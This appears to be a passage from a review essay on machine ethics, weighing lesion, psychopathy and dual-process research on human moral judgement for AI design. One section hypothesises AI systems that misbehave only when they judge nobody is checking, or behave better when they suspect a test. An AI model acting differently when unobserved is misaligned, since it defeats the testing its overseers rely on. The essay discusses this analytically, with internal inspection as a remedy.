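Other critics think that a moral agent must have the right motives as well as the right conduct. Beavers (2011), in *Moral machines and the threat of ethical nihilism*, worries that machine ethics now puts outputs above conscience and intention. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026), in *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory*, likewise object that Floridi and Sanders leave out mental states. In a 2015 paper on autonomous weapons, Duncan Purves and colleagues argued that a robot couldn't make decisions for the right reasons, even if those decisions were as good as a human soldier's or better, so its decisions would always lack something. Carissa Véliz argued in 2021 that algorithms lack the feeling a moral agent needs. In her view, an algorithm that has never felt pain can't understand what it means to inflict it, and its "values" are items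 on a list with numbers attached.

Richter describes a robot that had to fetch milk by the fastest route and learned from records of human behaviour to attend to crying babies on the way. Richter objects that this kind of training reinforces whatever is already in the data, whether or not it is justified. The robot helps babies because the people in its data did, and if they had ignored babies, it would have learned to do the same.

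Many functionalists would concede part of this. Misselhorn denies that functional moral agents are responsible for what they do, and accepts that they may lack consciousness. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that current models lack moral competence if it requires motivation and concern for others. But the practical question is whether the models are safe to use, and a robot's help benefits a baby just as much if the robot deserves no praise for it.

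But reasons also matter for safety, because they affect how someone will act when circumstances change. Kant's example was a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because honesty is good for business. Daily inspections would find nothing wrong, but his customers are safe only until cheating becomes more profitable. In a 2026 roadmap for testing moral competence, which Libert and his colleagues discuss, Julia Haas and colleagues raise a similar concern that language models may imitate the surface of moral reasoning with no stable commitment behind it.

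### When the tests stop

Two systems can agree on every test and still behave differently afterwards. For example, one hospital booking program might always put the sickest patients first, while another does the same except when a rare combination of circumstances, present in one booking in 10,000, leads it to favour the well insured. If the hospital checks 1,000 bookings at random, it has about a 90% chance of missing the difference, since 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one bad booking, it would need to check about 30,000, which is tedious but possible.

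The second program might misbehave only when it judges that nobody is checking. If its judgement is good, the hospital has almost no chance of catching the program, however many bookings it examines. Armstrong and Mindermann's AI had a complete account of what a person would do and still couldn't work out the person's goals. Testers have less information, because they see only what a system does while they are testing it.

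A milder case would be a language model that breaks its safety rules in far fewer tests than its predecessor did, but also says more often that it is probably being tested. Some of the improvement might disappear when the model doesn't suspect a test, and the developer couldn't tell from the results how much.

This problem counts heavily against the claim that only observed behaviour matters, but it doesn't show that an AI must resemble a brain. The testers don't know how the model decides, and they could find out by examining it. Mineault and colleagues call such checking assurance and treat it as a separate part of AI safety. Neuroscience contributes mainly by supplying methods for studying a complicated network from the inside. For instance, researchers might look for the internal activity that accompanies a model's suspicion, much as they have found activity tied to fear or sadness, and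 test whether suppressing that activity changes the model's behaviour.

A brain-like AI would need the same inspection, because people generally behave better when they think someone is watching. Drivers, for example, slow down for speed cameras. Mineault and colleagues add that a copied brain could turn out differently from the original if the copy were slightly wrong or had different experiences, as even identical twins do.

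Resemblance to the brain might still make the job easier, because people have long practice in guessing how others will act in new situations, and some of that skill might carry over to a machine that worked as they do. This is a reason to prefer a brain-like design if one is available, but it doesn't show that other designs can't be safe. Inspection, however, will work only if the model has a settled policy to find. If Libert and his colleagues' more pessimistic explanation is correct, current models have none, and safety would have to come from limits on what a model can do.

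## Whether moral conduct in humans depends on emotion

Damasio's argument for giving AI feelings rests on the claim that people cannot behave well without emotion. Elliot's history fits the claim, but he is only one case. Researchers have since presented the same moral stories to groups of patients with damage in different parts of the brain. The groups are small because few people have damage confined to one region, and some of the results are the opposite of what Elliot's history would suggest.

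### Damage to the vmPFC in adulthood

Koenigs and colleagues wanted to know whether emotion helps to produce moral judgements or only follows from them. If people first judge that pushing the man off the footbridge is wrong and then feel upset, losing that feeling should not change their judgement. If feeling upset helps them reach the judgement, losing the feeling should change their answers, but only for stories that are upsetting.

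The six patients suffered the damage as adults, four from burst aneurysms and two from tumour surgery. All six had weak bodily responses to disturbing pictures. Based on interviews and relatives' reports, a clinician rated five of them as severely lacking in empathy, embarrassment and guilt. Their IQs ranged from 84 to 143.

Everyone answered yes or no to 50 stories. Eighteen had no moral content, 11 involved "impersonal" acts such as diverting the trolley, and 21 involved "personal" ones such as pushing the man. The patients answered the first two kinds much as everyone else did. Eight of the personal stories were easy, such as one about abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. Every patient and nearly everyone in the comparison groups rejected these acts. The other 13 were hard, such as one about smothering a baby to save several people. A larger share of the patients than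 of the comparison groups approved of the act in every hard story.

On the hard stories, the patients' odds of approving were 4.7 times those of healthy people. If a healthy person had an even chance of approving a sacrifice, a patient's chance would be about 82%. With only six patients, the difference barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. But *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* cites ten studies that found the same tendency in people with frontal damage or a dementia that affects the frontal lobes, so the result doesn't depend on these patients alone.

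Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients still knew two rules, that one shouldn't hurt people and that it is good to save lives. One rule was enough to give the normal answer in the easy stories, but in the hard ones the rules conflicted, and the patients lacked the feeling that usually settles the matter. On this account, emotion is needed for a fairly narrow set of judgements. A separate group of healthy people rated the easy stories just as emotional as the hard ones, so a patient could evidently reject a very upsetting act without feeling the usual upset.

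In *A psychophysiological investigation of moral judgment after ventromedial prefrontal damage*, Moretto, Làdavas and colleagues (2010) measured emotion while people considered the stories. They recorded skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly under stress, in eight vmPFC patients, seven people with brain damage elsewhere and 18 healthy people. The vmPFC patients approved 59% of the personal harms, about twice as many as either comparison group. Healthy people's skin conductance rose more before they approved such a harm than before they rejected one, as if they had to overcome an emotional aversion to approve it. The vmPFC patients showed no such difference. Healthy people with stronger responses also approved fewer sacrifices.

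This makes it more likely that the missing feeling explains the unusual answers, but doesn't prove it, because the same injury could have caused both separately.

In *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent* (2010), Young, Bechara and colleagues had people judge failed attempts to hurt someone, rather than choices about sacrificing someone. vmPFC patients judged the attempts more leniently than other people did. Young and colleagues had predicted this because such patients respond especially weakly to things they have to infer or imagine, compared with things that actually happen. They have to infer a would-be murderer's intention, and also the suffering of a man in a story. The patients may therefore still have strong feelings about what happens to them directly.

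### Anger without guilt

One test is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. A person who cared only about money would accept any offer. According to *The role of social cognition in decision making*, most people turn down offers of less than about a third of the total because they find them unfair.

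Koenigs and Tranel (2007), in *Irrational economic decision-making after ventromedial prefrontal damage*, gave each participant 22 offers from different proposers for splitting ten dollars. Patients with vmPFC damage refused offers of one, two or three dollars more often than the comparison groups did. If the damage had simply removed emotion, they should have accepted whatever they could get. They seem instead to have been angrier about the insulting offers, or less able to control their anger. Heinzelmann, Ugazio and Tobler (2012), in *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making*, likewise describe patients with this damage as emotionally blunted in general but quicker to react to events around them.

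Economists have a simple way to describe someone who has too little of one social emotion and plenty of another. In a common model, the value of an outcome to a person is

U = own money − α × (amount behind the other player) − β × (amount ahead of the other player)

where α measures something like envy and β something like guilt. Suppose the proposer keeps eight dollars and offers two. Accepting is worth 2 − 6α and refusing is worth 0, so anyone with an α above one third will refuse. Now suppose the same person has ten dollars and may give some to somebody who has none. Giving away one dollar costs a dollar but narrows the lead by two, so it is worthwhile only if β is above one half. A person with a high α and a low β will throw away money to avoid being treated unfairly, and then treat others unfairly.

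*Economic Games Quantify Diminished Sense of Guilt in Patients* fits a model with terms for guilt and envy to the choices of six vmPFC patients and finds that they showed too little guilt. A specific lack of guilt fits their behaviour outside the laboratory better than a general loss of feeling would. It also makes the patients a poor stand-in for a machine that has no emotions, because they still get angry and such a machine would not.

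Researchers still disagree about what the vmPFC does. Hu and Jiang (2014), in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, argue that it helps regulate emotion, while others think it combines emotion with other information to reach a moral judgment. If it mainly regulates emotion, these studies show what happens when people's feelings are poorly regulated, so they don't establish what happens when people have no feelings.

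### Damage that makes people refuse to sacrifice anyone

Damage to two other regions, one of them the hippocampus, has pushed people's answers the other way. People need the hippocampus to form memories and picture scenes. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) gave almost the same 50 stories to five men with hippocampal damage. The patients approved fewer sacrifices than 11 healthy men did. The patients' skin conductance was higher than normal, and they said they had gone by emotional instinct.

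In one story, the reader commands a submarine that is running out of air. A wounded crew member will die whatever happens, and shooting him now would leave enough air for the rest. McCormick and colleagues think that healthy people weigh their horror at the shooting against a mental picture of what will happen if they don't shoot, while patients who can't form that picture respond mainly to the horror.

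Evidence from another group of patients, whose damage included the hippocampus, is less clear. Their answers were normal overall, but a minority approved many more sacrifices than usual.

*Breakdown of utilitarian moral judgement after basolateral amygdala damage* (van Honk, Terburg and colleagues, 2022) reports a much larger effect. The basolateral amygdala is part of the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain that is important for fear and for learning what matters. Van Honk's group tested five South Africans with Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare genetic disorder that had left calcium deposits in the basolateral amygdala on both sides of the brain but spared the rest of the amygdala. The group compared them with 11 healthy people from the same rural area who had the same religion and similar IQs.

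| Story | Healthy people who would sacrifice | Patients who would sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| Divert the trolley, killing one to save five | 11 of 11 | 0 of 5 |
| Sacrifice one person in a vaccine test to save millions | 10 of 11 | 0 of 5 |
| Encourage a vaccine that protects many but makes a few ill | More than half | More than half |

Across all the sacrificial stories, the patients said yes 61 percentage points less often than the healthy people. On moral stories where nobody's life was at stake, the gap was 8 points and could have been due to chance. The patients understood the stories. When the researchers asked about the trolley, four of the five patients said that sacrificing the one person was too upsetting, or "hurts too much", while all the healthy people mentioned the five lives that would be saved.

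Van Honk and colleagues think that this region lets people value an act by its expected results (model-based valuation), and that without it the patients judged only the act itself. Even if they are wrong, the study shows that damage to brain regions involved in emotion does not always make people more calculating. People who approve the sacrifice may need emotion too, because someone who felt nothing for the five workers would have no obvious reason to save them.

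In an earlier game, these patients had invested twice as much in strangers as healthy people did, without expecting a fair return, and van Honk and colleagues speculated that they didn't put themselves ahead of others. *Steeper social discounting after human basolateral amygdala damage* (Kalenscher, Lüpken and colleagues, 2025) reports that five people with the same disease and the same damage were not unusually kind. Each of them chose eight people, placed them on a scale of closeness from 1 (the person they felt closest to) to 100 (a stranger in the street), and decided how much of a sum of money to share with each.

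People usually give less to those they feel less close to, which psychologists call social discounting. A common formula for it is

amount given = g / (1 + kN)

where N is the distance, g is what the person would give at no distance at all, and k is how fast generosity fades. With made-up figures of g = $50 and k = 0.02, someone gives their closest friend $49 and a stranger about $17. If k rises to 0.1, the friend still gets $45 but the stranger gets less than $5. The patients were less generous overall than 16 healthy people, and their giving fell more steeply with distance. Differences in empathy, personality or the size of their social networks didn't explain it.

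People with this damage may refuse to harm a stranger even to save millions of lives, yet share less of their money with strangers than other people do. Their answers to trolley problems would therefore be a poor way to predict their conduct.

### Damage in childhood

The adults in these vmPFC studies had learned right from wrong before they were injured, and Koenigs's explanation of their answers relies on that. Studying them can't show whether people need emotion to acquire values. To learn that, researchers have to study people who suffered the damage early in life.

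Anderson, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1999) described two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage as infants. Like Elliot, they behaved very badly despite normal intelligence. Unlike him, they also reasoned poorly about moral problems, which suggests that they had never properly learned the rules. *The neurobiology of moral sense* adds that people with early damage may keep behaving this way despite repeated attempts to correct them.

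*Arrested development* (Taber-Thomas et al., 2014) compared people whose vmPFC was damaged while they were growing up with people whose damage came in adulthood. The early-damage group was more willing to approve of breaking moral rules or hurting others for their own benefit, while the adult-damage group rejected such acts, as healthy people do. In one such scenario, from the set Koenigs's group used, a driver leaves a bleeding hiker by the road to protect the car's leather seats. A patient like Elliot, whose damage came in adulthood, would be expected to reject that choice.

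One explanation is that children learn morality through emotion. A child who hits a playmate sees the tears, is scolded and feels awful. After this happens enough times, the thought of hitting someone feels bad in advance. A child who never feels awful may learn little from the same scoldings. Someone whose emotions fail only in adulthood would keep the lesson, at least well enough to state it when asked.

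This is better evidence for Damasio's side than anything from adults, but there isn't much of it. Early brain damage can also disrupt attention, planning, schooling and family life, and any of these disruptions might slow moral learning. *Moral reasoning, moral decision‐making, and empathy in Korsakoff's syndrome* cites work showing that adolescents with traumatic brain injuries give less mature reasons for their moral decisions than healthy adolescents. However, such injuries often affect much more than one region. The vmPFC may also matter because it helps people learn from reward and punishment in general, in which case a lack of moral feeling is only part of the problem.

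Rosenberger, Eisenegger and colleagues (2019), in *The Human Basolateral Amygdala Is Indispensable for Social Experiential Learning*, concluded that people need this region to learn from social experience, such as learning by trial and error whom to trust. Yet van Honk's patients, who were born with a disease that damages the region, had learned that killing is wrong and held to that rule more rigidly than anyone else. The calcium deposits that cause the damage may have built up slowly, so perhaps the patients learned the rule while the region still worked. If they didn't, people can acquire at least one firm moral rule without it.

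### Knowing and caring

Psychopaths are another group whose moral emotions are weak from early on. In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser tested 14 psychopathic offenders in a Dutch forensic hospital, 23 other offenders from the same hospital and 35 healthy men. After a stressful task, levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose in the other two groups but not noticeably in the psychopaths. But the three groups' answers to 21 sacrificial and other moral dilemmas didn't differ significantly. All three found personal harms less acceptable than impersonal ones.

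Cima and colleagues conclude that people don't need normal emotions to tell right from wrong, though they may need them to care about the difference. They suggest that emotion changes how bad a wrong seems after some other process has identified it as wrong.

Fourteen people are too few to show that two groups are the same. In eight of the 11 personal stories where the harm would benefit others, the psychopaths approved more often on average, by 20 to 40 percentage points in four of them. To check for lying, the researchers also asked direct questions, such as how important it is not to steal, and the psychopaths gave ordinary answers. This is weak evidence that they were being honest, because someone confined in a forensic hospital has strong reasons to know the right answer and give it.

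Later work mostly supports a weaker version of the claim. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) note that studies of explicit moral judgement had not found consistent deficits in psychopaths. A meta-analysis by Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2018) found that people with more psychopathic traits gave slightly more utilitarian answers and reasoned slightly worse about moral problems. These effects were real but far too small to account for the difference in how psychopaths behave. Taber-Thomas's group found psychopaths more willing to approve of selfish harms. Cima's group did not, but only three of the stories it used involved such harms.

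Older research also found that psychopaths have trouble separating moral rules from conventions. Most adults think hitting a waiter is much worse than wearing pyjamas to a restaurant, and not just because more people have forbidden it. Adult psychopaths tend to treat both as equally forbidden. Cima and colleagues point out that the researchers used stories written for children, and that young psychopaths make the opposite mistake and permit nearly everything. If the finding holds up, psychopaths may know which acts are wrong in roughly the way a tourist knows which acts are illegal, without seeing what is bad about them. "Knowing right from wrong" would then cover two kinds of knowledge, and yes-or-no dilemmas would test only the shallower kind.

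Cima's group inferred from the psychopaths' crimes and flat emotional responses that they don't care about right and wrong, but didn't measure caring in the dilemmas. Psychopaths are also impulsive, and 64% of those in the study had a substance abuse diagnosis, against 39% of the other offenders. Either problem might lead a person to do things even when he knows they are wrong and cares that they are. The other offenders' stress hormones rose normally, yet 35% of them had committed murder, compared with 29% of the psychopaths. A normal stress response is therefore not enough to ensure good conduct, whatever emotion contributes to it.

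### From patients to machines

The first step in inferring anything about AI from these patients is already difficult, because a lesion rarely removes one part of the brain and leaves the others as they were. McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, point out that damage to either region probably also cuts some of the fibres that join them. Most of Koenigs's group had burst aneurysms, and such patients often have a metal clip in the brain that prevents doctors from using MRI to see exactly what is missing.

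Healthy regions may also start to behave differently. *The Basolateral Amygdalae and Frontotemporal Network Functions for Threat Perception* reports scans of five people with basolateral amygdala damage as they looked at threatening faces and bodies. They had less activity than healthy people in part of the temporal lobe and more in several prefrontal areas, including the lower part of the medial prefrontal cortex. If this also happens when they consider a trolley story, their refusals might come partly from an overactive prefrontal cortex. Van Honk and colleagues similarly propose that the basolateral amygdala normally restrains the vmPFC.

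A brain that develops with a disease may also compensate for the damage. Two imaging studies had linked the amygdala to the framing effect, in which people choose differently depending on whether the same option is described as a loss or a gain. In *Framing effect following bilateral amygdala lesion*, Talmi, Hurlemann and colleagues (2010) still found the effect in two people with Urbach-Wiethe disease whose amygdalae had degenerated completely on both sides. They suggest that the amygdala may take part in these decisions without causing the effect, or that the disease may not be a good model of amygdala loss.

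The second step is to infer what a machine needs from what humans lose. AI engineers make a related distinction between deleting part of a trained neural network to see what it can no longer do, which is called ablation, and training a network without that part from the start. Suppose a network that recognises animals relies on one group of units to detect fur. If an engineer deletes those units, the network may stop recognising cats. A network trained without them from the start may learn to detect fur with other units, or to recognise cats by their ears, and do just as well.

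A brain lesion in adulthood is like deleting units from a trained neural network. Elliot's brain had spent some thirty years learning to make decisions with a working ventromedial prefrontal cortex, so his difficulties show only how much he had come to rely on it.

People with early damage are more like the network trained from the start, so they matter more for AI. They had years to learn morality another way, and in the reported cases they didn't learn it well. But they had to learn from the lessons that children get, many of which depend on a child feeling bad when someone cries or is angry. A language model gets its moral knowledge from text, and training corrects it by changing its connections directly, which works whether or not the model minds being wrong. The childhood cases are therefore most relevant to an AI that learns as a child does, from rewards and other people's reactions,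 which is the kind Byrnes worries about. If the part of such an AI that registers other people's displeasure were faulty during training, its makers could expect it to learn the wrong values, and might find these hard to correct later.

Ordinary people seem to weigh an aversion to a harmful act against concern for its consequences, and lesions have opposite effects depending on which of the two they weaken. An AI could be unbalanced in the same way without ever having had emotions. If its makers trained it to avoid harmful acts but it was bad at predicting consequences, it might let five people die rather than touch the switch. If it predicted consequences very well but had no aversion to harmful acts, it might push the man. Its makers would have to get both the aversion and the concern for consequences right, but the lesion evidence doesn't show that either must be a feeling.

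## Whether moral judgement runs on two systems

Greene's dual-process theory holds that a fast, automatic, emotional process makes people recoil from pushing the man, while a slower, controlled process counts the lives of the five workers. The emotional response is weak in the switch case, so people usually decide by the count, but in the footbridge case it is strong and usually overrides the count. If he is right, "deontological" answers come mostly from the fast process and "utilitarian" ones from the slow process.

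He turned to psychology because no simple principle seemed to fit people's answers. A rule against using someone's body as a means would explain why pushing the man seems wrong, but it would also forbid diverting the trolley onto a side track that loops back to the main line, where the trolley would still hit the five if the lone worker's body didn't stop it. Most people still accept diverting the trolley in that case.

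### The scanner experiments

In *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, Greene (2001) reported two experiments with nine students in each. The students lay in a scanner and had up to 46 seconds to read and answer each of 60 dilemmas. Some dilemmas had no moral content, such as whether to take a bus or a train. Greene's team called a moral dilemma "personal" if the act would seriously hurt a particular person or group and did more than redirect an existing threat. Examples were pushing the man and throwing people off a sinking lifeboat. The other moral dilemmas were "impersonal", such as whether to keep the money in a lost wallet.

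Personal dilemmas produced more activity than the other two kinds in three areas that earlier research had linked to emotion. They produced less in parts of the parietal lobe linked to working memory, which holds information in mind for a short time. Emotional words alone did not activate the emotional areas in five volunteers, so upsetting vocabulary alone does not explain the response to personal dilemmas. A technical problem kept the team from imaging the orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps with the region Elliot lost.

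The experiments compared kinds of story, so they could not show how brain activity differs between approving a sacrifice and rejecting it. *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (Greene, Nystrom and colleagues, 2004) looked for that difference within the personal dilemmas, such as whether to smother a crying baby whose noise will lead enemy soldiers to a group in hiding. The team used response times to separate hard dilemmas from easy ones. Hard dilemmas produced more activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, which many researchers link to conflict between possible responses, and in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which they link to abstract reasoning and self-control. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was also more active when people approved the sacrifice than when they rejected it.

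This fits the theory, but another result from the scans does not. Quinlan and Cohen (2025) point out in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* that approval also correlated with activity in an area that Greene's team had associated with emotion. The team conceded that utilitarian judgements are not purely a matter of "cognition".

### The response times

Greene's team had also predicted that people who approve of pushing the man would be slow to answer, because they have to overcome the alarm. In the Stroop task, people are similarly slow to name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in green, because they read the word automatically and have to ignore it. In the second 2001 experiment, people did take longer to approve personal harms than to reject them, and the other dilemmas showed no such gap.

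In 2009 Jonathan McGuire and three colleagues reanalysed these data and found that a few dilemmas had created the gap. Almost everyone had quickly rejected some of the personal harms because there was no good reason to commit them. Suppose people split evenly on ten hard dilemmas, taking 7 seconds whichever answer they give, and everyone rejects ten easy ones in 4 seconds. The average approval takes 7 seconds, and the average rejection takes (5 × 7 + 10 × 4)/15 = 5 seconds. Approval looks two seconds slower, although nobody took longer to approve than to reject any dilemma. When McGuire's group removed the easy cases, the predicted gap disappeared.

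Greene (2009), in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, accepted this and called it excellent detective work. He said the psychologist Liane Young had already pointed the problem out to him. But he argued that the theory did not depend on those response times or on his definition of "personal", which he had always regarded as a first guess. Some feature of the footbridge case could trigger an emotional response even if he had misidentified that feature.

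Later experiments helped clarify what that something is. Greene's group found that many more people would drop the man through a trapdoor by pulling a switch than would push him by hand. In 2022 Bence Bago and a large international team repeated the experiments in 45 countries. Physical force made the sacrifice less acceptable in every group of cultures they compared. In Western countries, force mattered most when the agent used the victim as a means of saving the others, but the evidence for this elsewhere was inconclusive. The trolley pattern is therefore real and widespread, but any theory of these judgements has to explain it, so it does not favour two systems over one.

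Greene also listed evidence that did not share the flaw in the 2001 response times. Patients with damage to emotional regions of the brain approved more sacrifices, as did people with more working memory and healthy people whom experimenters had put in a good mood, presumably because the mood weakened their emotional reaction. Some of this evidence is weak. In *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, 18 of 45 people in a control group approved of smothering the crying baby, but only 9 of 45 did so after rating pleasant stimuli, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Quinlan and Cohen note that the researchers who ran the working memory study concluded their data did not support the idea that people must override an emotional reaction to approve.

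### Judging with a second task

Scientific American's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* explains that interfering with a process can provide the evidence of cause that scans don't. Greene's team tried this in 2008 with 82 people and a set of hard personal dilemmas. The text of each dilemma appeared gradually on a screen, above a stream of digits. Half the time, participants also had to press a key whenever they saw a 5. If approving a sacrifice takes controlled thought, the extra task should interfere with approval but not with rejection.

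The extra task slowed approvals by about three quarters of a second and did not noticeably slow rejections, but people approved just as often as they did without it. That is a problem for the theory, because people who can't finish the reasoning should sometimes fall back on their emotional reaction and say no.

Greene thought individual differences might explain why approvals were not slower than rejections overall. With no digits to watch, participants who approved often were quicker to approve than to reject, while those who rarely approved were slower to approve. The digits slowed approvals in both groups. He suggested that some further process speeds up approval in people who are used to it. This is possible, but he proposed it after seeing the data.

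Larger experiments have mostly found that time pressure and extra mental tasks have little effect on the answers themselves. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, 543 people who had to answer quickly gave utilitarian answers to 48.6% of the dilemmas, and 559 people who had to wait gave them to 45.3%. The difference was not statistically significant, and it was in the opposite direction to the one Greene predicted. A second experiment, with 311 people, found no significant effect of an extra mental task.

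Zheng, Wang and Tian (2025), in *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?*, found the opposite effect. They asked 102 students to remember a pattern of dots while deciding whether to sacrifice one person. Students with a complicated pattern were more willing to do so than students with an easy one. The pattern made no difference when the students only had to let a friend carry out the sacrifice. Zheng and her colleagues suggest that worrying about being responsible for a death takes thought. If so, careful thought can also lead someone to refuse the sacrifice.

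Sixty-eight experiments, with 14,003 participants in total, have used extra tasks, time limits, tiredness or instructions to change how much people deliberate. In the pooled results, more deliberation raised utilitarian judgement by 0.06 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12). If half of people initially approved a sacrifice, an effect of that size would raise approval to 52 or 53%. This estimate may be too high, since small studies with unwelcome results seem to have gone unpublished. Two standard corrections for that turn the average slightly negative. But experiments that confirmed their method had worked averaged 0.11, which is reliably above zero but still small.

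Some researchers blame the yes-or-no question, because someone who approves a sacrifice may care a great deal about outcomes or very little about causing harm. They therefore add stories in which the harm does no good overall. Let U be the probability that concern for outcomes settles a person's answer, and let D be the probability that an aversion to causing harm settles it when outcomes don't. Then

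share rejecting useful harm = (1 − U)D

share rejecting useless harm = U + (1 − U)D

If people reject 50% of the useful harms and 80% of the useless ones, subtracting the first figure from the second gives U = 0.3, and D is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. On Greene's theory, more deliberation should raise U. In 12 studies with 2,577 participants, it raised U by an average of 0.11 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Quinlan and Cohen object that the method also assumes nobody makes a mistake when weighing the outcomes. If someone does, the formula counts the mistake as a lack of concern for outcomes.

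### Quick answers that count lives

The philosopher Guy Kahane and his colleagues argued that Greene had confused whether a judgement is utilitarian or deontological with whether it is intuitive or counterintuitive. In trolley cases the utilitarian answer is usually the counterintuitive one. But if a friend asks whether you like a present and you don't, telling a small lie produces the better result and comes naturally, while refusing to lie on principle takes effort. When Kahane's group scanned people judging both kinds of case, the differences in brain activity mostly followed whether the answer was intuitive rather than whether it was utilitarian. So people may use the slow process to reach any counterintuitive answer.

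Kahane had also doubted the test materials. He and Nicholas Shackel asked five professional philosophers to assess dilemmas adapted from Greene's. The philosophers judged that only 48% of the personal dilemmas and 45% of the impersonal ones offered a choice between a utilitarian and a deontological option.

Bago and De Neys directly tested which kind of answer comes first by having participants answer each dilemma as fast as they could, then reconsider it and give a final answer. If utilitarian answers come from slow correction, most people whose final answer is utilitarian should first give a deontological one.

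| First answer | Final answer | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Utilitarian | About 11% |
| Deontological | Deontological | About 10% |
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | About 74% |

Of the final utilitarian answers, 87.5% had been utilitarian from the start. Some of the dilemmas were impersonal, like the switch case, and Greene never claimed that those trigger a strong emotional response. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people normally need slow reasoning to reach a utilitarian answer.

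People who reject the sacrifice also seem to notice quickly what it would achieve. In *Dual processes and moral conflict*, people were less confident about dilemmas in which rules and consequences conflicted, and an extra memory task did not remove this effect. De Neys and others therefore prefer a hybrid model, in which both answers occur to people at once and they usually choose the stronger one. People think longer and change their minds more often when the two are about equally strong.

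That would also avoid a difficulty in Greene's account of the response times. As Quinlan and Cohen point out, if a fast process and a slow one ran independently, the fast one would nearly always finish first, and the slow one could not delay it. Interference would occur only if the person had to wait for both processes to finish, but then rejections should be slow as well. Greene never specified the competition between the processes precisely enough to say which of these happens.

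The hybrid model keeps Greene's idea of competing considerations but drops the match between a judgement's speed and its moral content. It fits the current evidence better, but it needs careful testing, because researchers can make almost any result fit by deciding afterwards which intuition must have been stronger.

### Stored values and predicted outcomes

In 2013 the psychologists Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett separately proposed versions of the theory that do not set emotion against reason. Both psychologists borrowed two ways of assigning value from reinforcement learning research. Model-free valuation scores an act by how similar acts have turned out before, while model-based valuation scores it by its predicted outcome. Someone who flicks the light switch during a power cut is relying on model-free valuation, even though they could easily predict that nothing will happen.

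A simple learner updates its stored value after each experience by the rule

new value = old value + α × (result − old value)

where α sets how fast it learns. Suppose that whenever a child pushes someone, the tears and the scolding are worth −10, and that α is 0.1. The stored value of pushing is −1 after the first push, about −6.5 after ten and about −9.6 after thirty. The child's experience with levers is mostly harmless, so their value stays near zero. The rule keeps no record of why pushing turned out badly, so the low score still applies on a footbridge where a push would save lives.

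Suppose a person combines the two kinds of value like this, approving an act if its score is above zero:

score = w × predicted outcome + (1 − w) × stored value

Here w is the weight a person puts on outcomes, between 0 and 1, and 1 − w is the weight on an action's stored value. Saving five people when one dies is worth +4 in both trolley cases. Suppose the stored value is −1 for pulling a lever and −10 for pushing someone. The person then approves of pushing only if 4w − 10(1 − w) is above zero, so w must exceed 10/14, or about 0.71.

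| Act | Predicted outcome | Stored value | Score when w = 0.5 | Approved if w exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the lever | +4 | −1 | +1.5 | 0.2 |
| Push the man | +4 | −10 | −3 | 0.71 |

Anyone with a w between 0.2 and 0.71 will give the common pair of answers. The formula also accounts for the looped track, because pulling a lever has the same stored value whether or not the track loops.

It makes sense of another experiment, in which Bastien Trémolière and Jean-François Bonnefon varied the number of people saved. Suppose a memory task lowers w from 0.75 to 0.6. When pushing saves five people, its score falls from +0.5 to −1.6, and the person's answer changes from yes to no. When it saves 500, the outcome is worth +499 and the score is still about +295, so the answer stays yes. Trémolière and Bonnefon found that the memory task reduced approval when the sacrifice saved five people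 but not when it saved 500. Quinlan and Cohen mention a rival reading of the same results, in which the larger number mattered only under the memory task or time pressure, as if these made people more sensitive to outcomes.

The weak results of the load experiments may also be less of a problem for this version. A trolley story tells readers who will live and die, so they hardly have to predict anything. An extra task might matter more in real situations, where most of the effort goes into working out the consequences.

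Almost nobody has pushed a person to their death, so the stored value must come from milder acts, and some evidence suggests that it can. Cushman and his colleagues had volunteers perform simulated violence they knew was harmless, such as firing a replica gun at an experimenter. The volunteers' blood vessels constricted more than when they watched someone else do it or made similar nonviolent movements. They had no bad outcome to predict, so they seem to have been reacting to the act itself. Crockett adds a third, "Pavlovian" system of inborn reactions, which could make violence aversive without any practice.

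A stored dislike of pushing cannot explain all moral judgements, though. As May and colleagues describe, people also distinguish between acting and failing to act, and between harm as a means and harm as a side effect. A single value attached to "pushing" cannot capture these differences in how the agent brings the harm about. The stored values would have to attach to much richer descriptions of acts, and researchers would have to specify those descriptions before seeing people's answers.

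### Two systems in an AI

None of this shows that aligned AI needs two systems. Greene himself allowed that a single system could, in principle, weigh the features of a "personal" harm against the number of lives saved and give the same answers. An AI could also use the formula above without keeping its two values in separate parts. Even if the human brain does have two systems, that may be because looking up an old score is quicker than working out a new one, and a machine might not be as short of time.

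The combination may still be a useful design. MuZero, the game-playing program, searches through possible moves with a learned model and uses learned estimates to judge the positions it reaches. In moral decisions, a stored aversion could protect an AI against bad predictions. Suppose someone falsely tells a hospital's AI that leaking a patient's records will save lives, with a net benefit of +4. An AI that scores only outcomes will leak them. One with w = 0.5 and a stored value of −10 for leaking will refuse, because leaking scores −3.

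But a bolder liar could promise a benefit of +500, raising the score to +245, and the AI would leak the records. An engineer who never wants this to happen needs an outright ban rather than a large negative number. Either method can stop the AI from helping when the emergency is real. Stored values can also go out of date. An AI that its makers have often penalised for deleting files may hesitate to delete a virus.

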